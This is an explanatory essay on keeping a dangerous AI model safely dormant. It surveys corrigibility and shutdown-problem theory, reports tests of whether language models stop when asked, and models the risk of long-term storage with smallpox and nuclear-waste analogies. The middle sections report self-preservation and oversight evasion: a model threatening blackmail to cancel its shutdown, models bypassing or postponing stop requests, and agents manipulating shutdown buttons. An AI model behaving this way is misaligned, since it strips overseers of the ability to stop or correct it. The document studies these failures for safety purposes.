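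A program that repairs data can check its work against a fingerprint of the original, but nobody has a correct version of the sealed model to compare it with. The model would have to rely on its own standard for what counts as a fault, and that standard may be faulty too. Giving the job to a separate correcting part doesn't help unless that part is itself correct. It would need to be checked, and if another AI component does the checking, that component needs checking too. This chain ends only at a component that people can verify by some other means.

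Repeating the repairs doesn't remove the faults the model fails to detect. If it has 100 faults and detects 90, it can remove those 90 on the first pass. A second pass will find nothing, because the model doesn't classify the other ten as faults.

A wrong aim is likely to be among those ten. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues explain that an agent built to maximise something will usually get more of it by continuing to maximise it. It therefore has an incentive to protect its aim, even if it understands that its makers intended a different one.

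Every change also makes earlier inspections out of date. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers trained on single questions and answers. In one example, the model answers "Are you alive?" by saying that it is not biologically alive, then gives reasons why its continued operation matters. The researchers then tested the models in 36 longer scenarios about events such as shutdown and replacement. Training on answers of this sort produced the strongest self-preserving behaviour, and in one conversation the model clearly argued for its own survival, though it did not refuse or deceive. The researchers wanted this result, so the experiment doesn't show that self-repair would cause it by accident. But they would have learned little about the trained model by inspecting it before the training.

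*AGI and Lock-in* suggests ways to stop AI systems from drifting from their original values. An institution could frequently reset them to a well-tested state, or have many slightly different systems vote on each decision. But a reset is useful only if the original state was good, and people fear the sealed model's original state. Voting removes random errors but not a fault that all the voters share.

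A more modest hope is that the model would accept being off. Its acceptance would matter only while it is running, including the hours around its first shutdown.

### Corrigibility and utility indifference

Soares and colleagues set a high standard for corrigibility. A corrigible agent should:

- tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not manipulate or deceive its programmers;
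- tend to repair safety measures such as an off-switch if they break, or at least report the damage;
- preserve its programmers' ability to shut it down, even when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

Researchers have studied a toy agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, its programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It scores points for its normal work if nobody presses the button, and for shutting down if somebody does. If the work is worth 10 points and shutting down is worth 2, the agent gains 8 by preventing people from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 15, it gains 5 by getting somebody to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

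Utility indifference is a way to remove both incentives. The designers add a correction to the score for shutting down:

correction = expected score if nobody presses − expected score if somebody presses

In the first case the correction is 10 − 2 = 8, so shutting down is now worth 10, the same as working. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will shut down when somebody presses the button, and that it won't sacrifice any of its normal work to make a press more or less likely.

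But the agent won't sacrifice any work to keep the button effective either. In one example, it writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machinery obey the button would cause even a slight delay, the agent leaves that feature out. A sealed model designed this way would stop when told to, but it might leave behind a helper program that nobody could stop.

The agent can also use the button to "manage the news". Suppose it will score 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, it expects to score 5. If it builds a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected score without a press is 10. The correction then makes a press worth 10 too, so the agent prefers to build the device. Soares and colleagues thought that a different kind of reasoning might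 fix this, but that the failure to maintain the button would be harder to fix. They concluded that the problem was still wide open.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot an incentive to keep its off switch working. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

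Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The robot's options are then worth:

- acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a human who is always right: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could do either good or harm.

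But if the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, the robot gains 10 with probability 0.6 × (1 − e) and loses 10 with probability 0.4 × e. Deferring is then worth

6 − 10e

This is less than 2, the value of acting, if e is above 0.4. With equal gains and losses, a robot that thinks the action is probably good should defer only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Human error rate above which acting is better |
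|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Sometimes the robot would be right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off-switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is fallible, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that too much uncertainty makes the robot too inefficient to be useful, though a custodian who wants no work from the system could accept that.

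Opacity is a bigger problem for the sealed model's custodian because it makes people more likely to misjudge a proposed action. An overseer who can't tell whether the action is harmful will do little better than chance. In the example, deferring to an overseer who is wrong 50% of the time is worth only 1, so even a well-meaning robot would prefer to act.

The main objection is that all this assumes a robot that wants what is best for the human. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an AI to maximise people's internal satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The AI might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and be keen to learn, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. Its uncertainty makes it open to correction only on the questions its designers left open, and the sealed model's developer doesn't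 know whether the model has any such uncertainty.

### An AI that wants to be off

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down. People put obstacles in its way and remove them when it has done useful work. The obstacles can also act as tripwires. If the designers fear that the AI will learn to hack, they can lock the off-button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. An AI that acquired the skill would then use it to switch itself off.

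They also argue that shutdown is easier to define than a goal like human flourishing. An AI told to make a thousand paperclips might never stop checking that it had succeeded, but an AI that has shut down can't take any further steps to make sure.

Soares and colleagues rejected this kind of design because the AI might manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people could then shut it down, improve the design and try again. They also suggest a "slow shutdown", which cuts a misbehaving AI's computing power to almost nothing without fulfilling its goal of being shut down. This is a reasonable answer for their example, an AI that produces disturbing pictures, but it is much less reassuring if the most alarming thing the AI can do is help somebody release a pathogen.

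Storage adds another difficulty because somebody may restart the model. Goldstein and Robinson note that an AI seeking a temporary shutdown might first set up defences so that nobody could permanently disable it while it was off. An AI seeking permanent shutdown has less reason to do this, but storage wouldn't satisfy it, and at every restart it would have a motive to get its weights deleted. They mention a particularly dangerous variant that regards all its copies as itself and might try to destroy the world so that none of them ever ran again. A shutdown-seeking AI may also resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, so the custodian might be unable to correct it.

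### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks which agents would leave a shutdown button alone while otherwise pursuing their goals competently. He proves three theorems about agents that meet certain conditions, most of which look harmless, such as having preferences that don't change when more options are available. In rough terms, they state that:

- An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
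- An agent that discriminates between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- An agent that is patient enough to be useful will pay a cost now to influence a press later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

For example, suppose an agent earns one point per step while it is running and values each step 10% less than the one before. Its future steps are worth 10 points in total, so it would sacrifice up to 10 points to avoid permanent shutdown. If it values each step only 1% less than the one before, it would sacrifice up to 100.

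To be sure that an agent won't interfere with the shutdown button, its designers need to know that it breaks at least one of Thornley's conditions. One approach is to train agents to have no preference between running for a longer or shorter time. In 2026, Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents that learned to collect coins on a grid efficiently without favouring longer or shorter games. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets a related condition, that an agent's preferences about its work and about its shutdown should not affect each other.

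Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that something will go badly wrong if the agent continues, so an agent that cares about people may then prefer to stop. Thorstad thinks it would take much more argument to show that an agent would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe. The objection is fair for AI systems in general, but it does little to reassure the sealed model's custodian, who can't tell from the weights whether the model cares about people.

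Thorstad also argues that agents with no preference about how long they live face a high "safety tax", because they pass up chances to do more good by running for longer. This loss would hardly matter to the sealed model's custodian. But giving the model any of these designs would mean retraining it, so the custodian would have to run it many times and then inspect it all over again.

### Do current models stop when asked?

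Most of this theory concerns idealised agents. The closest evidence about something like the sealed model comes from tests on language models.

Claude Opus 4 and other models misbehaved in Anthropic's replacement tests, although Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means. In a scenario Thorstad describes, Opus 4 learned from invented emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

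Thorstad calls a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive assessment so far. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 bypassed the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, its rate fell to 2%.

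*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much larger test. The researchers took recordings of AI agents at work, inserted a stop request at various points, and gave each model the recording up to that point to see how it would respond. They used 150 tasks and sessions, six versions of the request, ten positions in each recording and seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from their operator.

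The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests based on a set of programming problems and 3.6% of those based on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The rate was 1.4% for recordings of real developers' sessions. The researchers also ran tests without the signature check, and some in which they hid a fake stop request in the data the agent was reading. The results on Terminal-Bench were:

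| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

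Without the check, models that seldom ignored a genuine request to stop were often easy to stop with a fake one. Both errors are failures for a company with customers. The sealed model's custodian would much rather have a model that stops too easily than one that ignores genuine requests, because it loses very little when a run ends early.

Models rarely disobeyed openly. In 77% of the failures in tests without the signature check, the model simply continued with the task. A custodian who watched only for open refusals would have missed most of the failures.

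### An aim or a misunderstanding?

Researchers disagree about whether these tests show a wish to keep running or only confusion about instructions. Thorstad leans towards confusion, because the models in the maths test had been told to finish a task and nobody had told them that a shutdown would do anything worse than interrupt it. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by stating the request more clearly and explaining how to comply. The models still complied when told that they would be wiped and replaced.

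*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) measures how often a small model chooses "keep" over "stop" in invented scenarios. It similarly warns that choosing "keep" doesn't show that the model has a motive to preserve itself. In University of California research covered by Fortune (2026), some models acted to keep other models running, so a wish for their own survival can't be the whole explanation.

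Biyani and colleagues' results support both readings. Some of the failures look like misunderstandings. The most common stated reason for continuing on Terminal-Bench was that the request looked suspicious. In the developers' sessions, nearly a fifth of the failures came from models that agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. When a warning told Kimi that it had nearly used up its budget and ordered it to stop, Kimi treated the warning as a reason to hurry.

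But in roughly 300 of the 63,000 tests, or about one in 200, a model failed to comply after the signature check confirmed the request was genuine. Some put off shutting down to finish their task first. Kimi, for instance, postponed one shutdown because its completed work was "unsubmitted".

An agent with an unfinished task has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it doesn't value its own existence, which is how the theorists expected resistance to shutdown to arise. Clear instructions seem to override that reason in most current models. The sealed model's custodian can give it clear instructions and avoid assigning it long tasks. An idle model has no assigned task to protect, though it may set itself one.

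The custodian can also put a timer on the power supply, a remedy that none of these tests measured. If the model runs on a single isolated machine, the timer will end the run whether or not the model complies. The model's willingness to stop matters if it can affect anything outside that machine, such as another copy of itself, the notes for its next run or the person who sets the timer.

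## How does the risk add up over decades?

A timer can stop a running model after an hour, but a stored model may have to stay off for decades. Error correction can keep the file intact for that long, but the people and institutions guarding it could fail in any year, so the chance of a failure grows the longer the model is stored.

### A constant yearly hazard

The yearly hazard, p, is the probability that dormancy ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. If the hazard never changes, the chance of staying dormant for n years is (1 − p)^n, as in Turchin's calculation for an oracle but with years in place of uses. The chance that the system becomes active within n years is therefore

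1 − (1 − p)^n

For three different hazards, this gives:

| Yearly hazard | Chance of activation within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

To keep the total risk below 1% over a century, the custodian needs a yearly hazard of about 0.01%, or roughly one failure in 10,000 years of storage. As with the risk per use, experience can't establish a figure that small. Thirty years without an activation would show, with 95% confidence, only that the hazard had been below about 10% a year. The custodian would have to base its case on its locks, staff and politics, but most of the people who will guard the vault over a century haven't been born yet.

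Extra copies raise the total, because the system stays dormant only if every copy does. With three independent copies at 0.1% each, the chance that at least one becomes active within a century is

1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26%

If a single event, such as a change of government, would open all three vaults or none, the risk stays near the 9.5% for one copy. But if two copies have a hazard of 0.1% and a third, poorly guarded copy has a hazard of 1%, the total risk is about 70%.

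The formula counts every activation, including harmless ones. If only one activation in ten would cause a catastrophe, a yearly hazard of 0.1% means a 0.01% yearly chance of catastrophe, or about 1% over a century.

### A hazard that rises or falls

The hazard probably won't stay constant. Custodians may get better locks and learn from other people's mistakes. On the other hand, cheaper computing lets more thieves run a stolen copy, and a rival's progress gives the custodian more reason to use its own. The following table starts from a hazard of 0.1% in each case:

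| Change in the hazard | Chance of activation within 20 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 10% each year | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Falls by 1% each year | 1.8% | 6.1% | 9.5% |
| Stays the same | 2.0% | 9.5% | Certain |
| Rises by 5% each year | 3.3% | 93% | Certain |

After 20 years, the best and worst cases differ by less than three percentage points, so a custodian could be in the worst case for that long without noticing.

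If the yearly hazard stays constant at any level above zero, the system will eventually activate. If the hazard falls over time, there is a chance that the system never activates, provided that the hazards for all future years add up to a finite total, H. When each yearly hazard is small, that chance is about e^(−H), where e is roughly 2.718. A hazard that starts at p and falls by a fraction f of its current value each year adds up to p ÷ f. For example, if the hazard starts at 0.1% and falls by 1% of its current value each year, H is 0.001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.1, and the chance that the system stays dormant forever is about 90%.

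The hazard has to keep falling for this to work. If it levels off at 0.01% a year, activation is again eventually certain, though it would take about 7,000 years to become more likely than not. Some levelling off seems likely, because better locks don't make a future government less likely to order the vault opened.

### One keyholder or all of them

The likelihood of such an order depends partly on how many people can give it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models a group in which any member can take some action alone. All members want what is best for everyone, but each estimates the action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful action therefore happens if even one member overestimates its value enough to act, and this becomes more likely as the group grows.

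If each of N members has a probability p of making this mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one of the paper's examples, the action's true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single person then acts wrongly about 16% of the time, while in a group of four, the chance that at least one member does is about 50%.

Suppose five keyholders make errors of this size when they consider activating the sealed model. The outcome depends heavily on how many of them have to agree:

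| Who has to agree | Chance of activation when its true value is −1 | Chance of no activation when its true value is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one keyholder | 58% | 0.01% |
| A majority | 3% | 3% |
| All five | 0.01% | 58% |

Bostrom and colleagues see a veto as the same problem in reverse, because it lets the most pessimistic member decide. Majority voting is one of the remedies they favour. For a model that could kill millions, wrongly leaving it off is usually less harmful than wrongly turning it on, so requiring unanimity to activate it seems better. But if destroying the model also requires unanimity, any one keyholder can block its destruction.

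The keyholders also face the decision again every year. If each of five has a 0.1% yearly chance of activating the model alone, the chance that at least one does so within a century is 39%. One of the paper's historical examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who reversed his own refusal. In 1939 he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. A war could change the minds of all five keyholders at once, and the 0.01% in the table is valid only if they judge independently.

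Keyholders who know about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it. A keyholder who is the only one who wants to act should suspect that they have overestimated the value of acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under certain assumptions, each member of a group of four should act only if they estimate that value to be above 1, rather than above zero. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore disputes the view that the curse affects every group, however its members reason.

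*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites Bostrom and colleagues' concession that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disagreed with his decision. This is a good reason to let any keyholder report a secret run without asking the others, though it hardly justifies letting one person start a dangerous model.

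### Smallpox virus

Smallpox virus has remained under guard in the decades since the disease was eradicated. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) names the only two authorised repositories, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the state research centre VECTOR in Koltsovo, Russia.

Governments have repeatedly planned to destroy these stocks, but both repositories still hold the virus in 2026. The original date for destruction was 1993, according to Grant's *WHO punts on smallpox*. In 1996, member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) chose June 1999 instead, according to WHO's *Smallpox*. In 2011 they reaffirmed that the virus should be destroyed, but made the date depend on research progress and a future consensus. They discussed the timing again in 2016 and put it back on the agenda for 2019.

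Research has been the main reason for the delay. The United States approved the first drug for smallpox in 2018, and most of WHO's advisory committee then wanted to keep live virus for work on more antiviral drugs, especially one that worked differently. According to a later paper for WHO's executive board, the committee considers this work more than a short-term task. WHO's *Progress reports* (2025) records that by the committee's meeting in November 2024, resistance to the first drug had appeared in some patients on long treatment, and that the committee again recommended work on new ones. Member states had also noted that the research helped in outbreaks of mpox, a related disease. Each extension may have been sensible, but together they have kept the virus 27 years past the 1999 date.

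Some 20 countries at one of the assemblies wanted the virus destroyed immediately, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Decisions required consensus, so they could not force the others to destroy it.

The last person known to have died of smallpox, Janet Parker, was a medical photographer who worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham. She fell ill in August 1978 and died a month later. Shooter (1980), in *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox*, had no doubt that she had caught a strain used in the laboratory, but could not establish how it reached her. It may have travelled through a service duct or on a colleague's hands or clothes. The university disputed much of the report and was prosecuted, but magistrates dismissed the case.

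Shooter counted escapes from British laboratories in 1973 and 1978, and possibly another in 1966. After the 1966 outbreak, two outside experts inspected the Birmingham laboratory and were satisfied with its safety. Two or three escapes in 13 years is a high rate, though measuring from one escape to another exaggerates it. These laboratories were working with the virus, so their record is a better guide to the risk from a model that researchers run from time to time than from one they leave on a disk.

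The 2014 discovery is closer to the case of a system kept in storage. On 1 July, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was clearing a shared cold room in Bethesda, Maryland, when he found 12 cardboard boxes that weren't his. FDA (2016) reports that they held 327 vials, made between about 1946 and 1964, six of them labelled as smallpox virus. Tests found live virus in six vials, including one strain nobody had known about. The CDC destroyed them in February 2015, with WHO officials watching.

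For more than three decades after eradication, the official list of places holding the virus was wrong. The FDA's review found that no single person was responsible for the cold room. The agency had also failed to make a complete inventory in 1980, when smallpox was eradicated, or in 2003, when new US controls on dangerous pathogens took effect. An independent panel could not find out who had brought the vials there, according to CIDRAP's *Panel's smallpox sample probe yields policy recommendations, lingering questions*. By contrast, WHO inspectors have repeatedly found the two official repositories secure, and on their latest visit to Atlanta, in spring 2026, they saw nothing that needed immediate correction.

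The developer could likewise forget a snapshot of the sealed model, and it would be harder to find because a file has no physical label or box. The model is also easy to copy without a trace, whereas a smallpox thief needs a laboratory and the skill to grow more virus.

Destroying the smallpox virus or the sealed model might not end the danger from either. In 2016 WHO's member states recognised that laboratories could make the virus from public information using common procedures. A rival laboratory could similarly train an equivalent of the sealed model. But newer AI systems might help people defend against an old one, or make it so ordinary that nobody bothers to steal it. Smallpox, by contrast, is as deadly as it was in 1980, and fewer people are immune because routine vaccination has ended.

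### Nuclear waste

US nuclear regulations limit how long planners may count on human guards. Operators of certain waste sites should maintain "active institutional controls" for as long as practicable. These include controlling access, doing maintenance and cleaning up leaks, according to the legal definition reproduced by J. J. Keller. But under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Assurance requirements*, the safety assessment may not count any benefit from these controls beyond 100 years after disposal. The Code's *Active institutional controls* sets the same limit for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a deep repository in New Mexico. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, also sets a 100-year limit for sites that hold low-level waste, counted from when the site passes to its long-term owner.

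From year 101, planners therefore have to assume that no guard will turn intruders away, so the site's rock and engineered barriers have to protect people. The planners were mainly thinking of someone drilling for oil or minerals without knowing what was buried there. The Environmental Protection Agency's 1985 standards limited individual exposures for 1,000 years after disposal, according to the Federal Register, so an assessment could not count on guards for the last 900 of those years.

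The limit stops planners from making a site look safe by assuming that institutions will last more than a century. It isn't a prediction that they will collapse by then. A custodian of the sealed model could apply the same test. Suppose the model's yearly hazard is 0.1% with guards and 2% with only a locked door and encryption. The total risk over 150 years is about 14% if the guards stay the whole time, and about 67% if they leave after 100 years.

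Even 100 years seems optimistic for keeping an AI model sealed. A driller who hits nuclear waste isn't looking for it, so warning signs might keep him away. Someone who breaks into the model's vault would probably know what the model is and want it, so a sign would only help them find it. Rock also contains nuclear waste without anyone's cooperation, whereas the model's custodian or its successors can open the vault whenever they choose. Encryption is the closest equivalent to that rock, but it doesn't protect the model from whoever holds the key, and someone may learn to break it.

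Unlike radioactive waste, the model does not decay, though it may become less dangerous relative to the systems around it. Suppose that better defences halve the expected harm from activating it every five years. If the yearly chance of activation stays constant, the expected harm from all future years adds up to less than eight years' worth at today's level, however long the custodian keeps the file. Newer systems could also make the model redundant without making it harmless. If many groups can already design the same pathogens as the model, stealing it adds little danger, but the overall danger is greater than when the custodian sealed it.

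### Dormancy with an end date

The custodian may not need a century. Dormancy has to last only until researchers can understand the model or destroy it safely, and the risk over a short period is much lower:

| Yearly hazard | Chance of activation within 5 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.2% |

For the total risk to stay below 1%, a custodian has to keep the yearly hazard below about 0.2% over five years, 0.05% over 20 years, or 0.01% over 100 years. A five-year plan can therefore tolerate about 20 times the yearly hazard of a hundred-year plan.

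This argument is strong if there is a good reason to expect an end. Let s be the chance each year that researchers learn enough to settle the model's fate, given that they haven't already. If s and p are both small and constant, the chance that activation comes first is about

p ÷ (p + s)

If the yearly hazard is 0.1% and researchers have a 10% chance of success each year, the chance that the system is activated before they succeed is about 1%. If their chance of success is only 1% a year, the risk rises to about 9%, nearly the same as for a century of storage. If they never succeed, a constant hazard makes activation certain eventually.

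People must also be able to recognise success. The custodian can erase its own copy without proving that no other copies exist. Nobody knows how to prove that, so it can't be the test of success.

Extensions are the main weakness of a time limit. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, each five-year extension adds a risk of only 0.5%, which one more promising study could easily seem to justify. Over twenty extensions, or a century, the total risk is 9.5%. Repeated extensions can happen even when the people in charge have agreed in principle on destruction, as with the smallpox stocks.

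A custodian could make extensions harder by reversing the default. WHO's members need a consensus to set a date for destroying the virus, so a few states can keep it in storage. The sealed model's keyholders could instead agree at the start to destroy it after five years unless all of them vote to keep it. With five keyholders and the error rates in the earlier example, they would wrongly reject a worthwhile extension 58% of the time. That would be a serious loss if the model were the only way to learn how the danger arose, but a smaller one if researchers could by then train a similar model to study.
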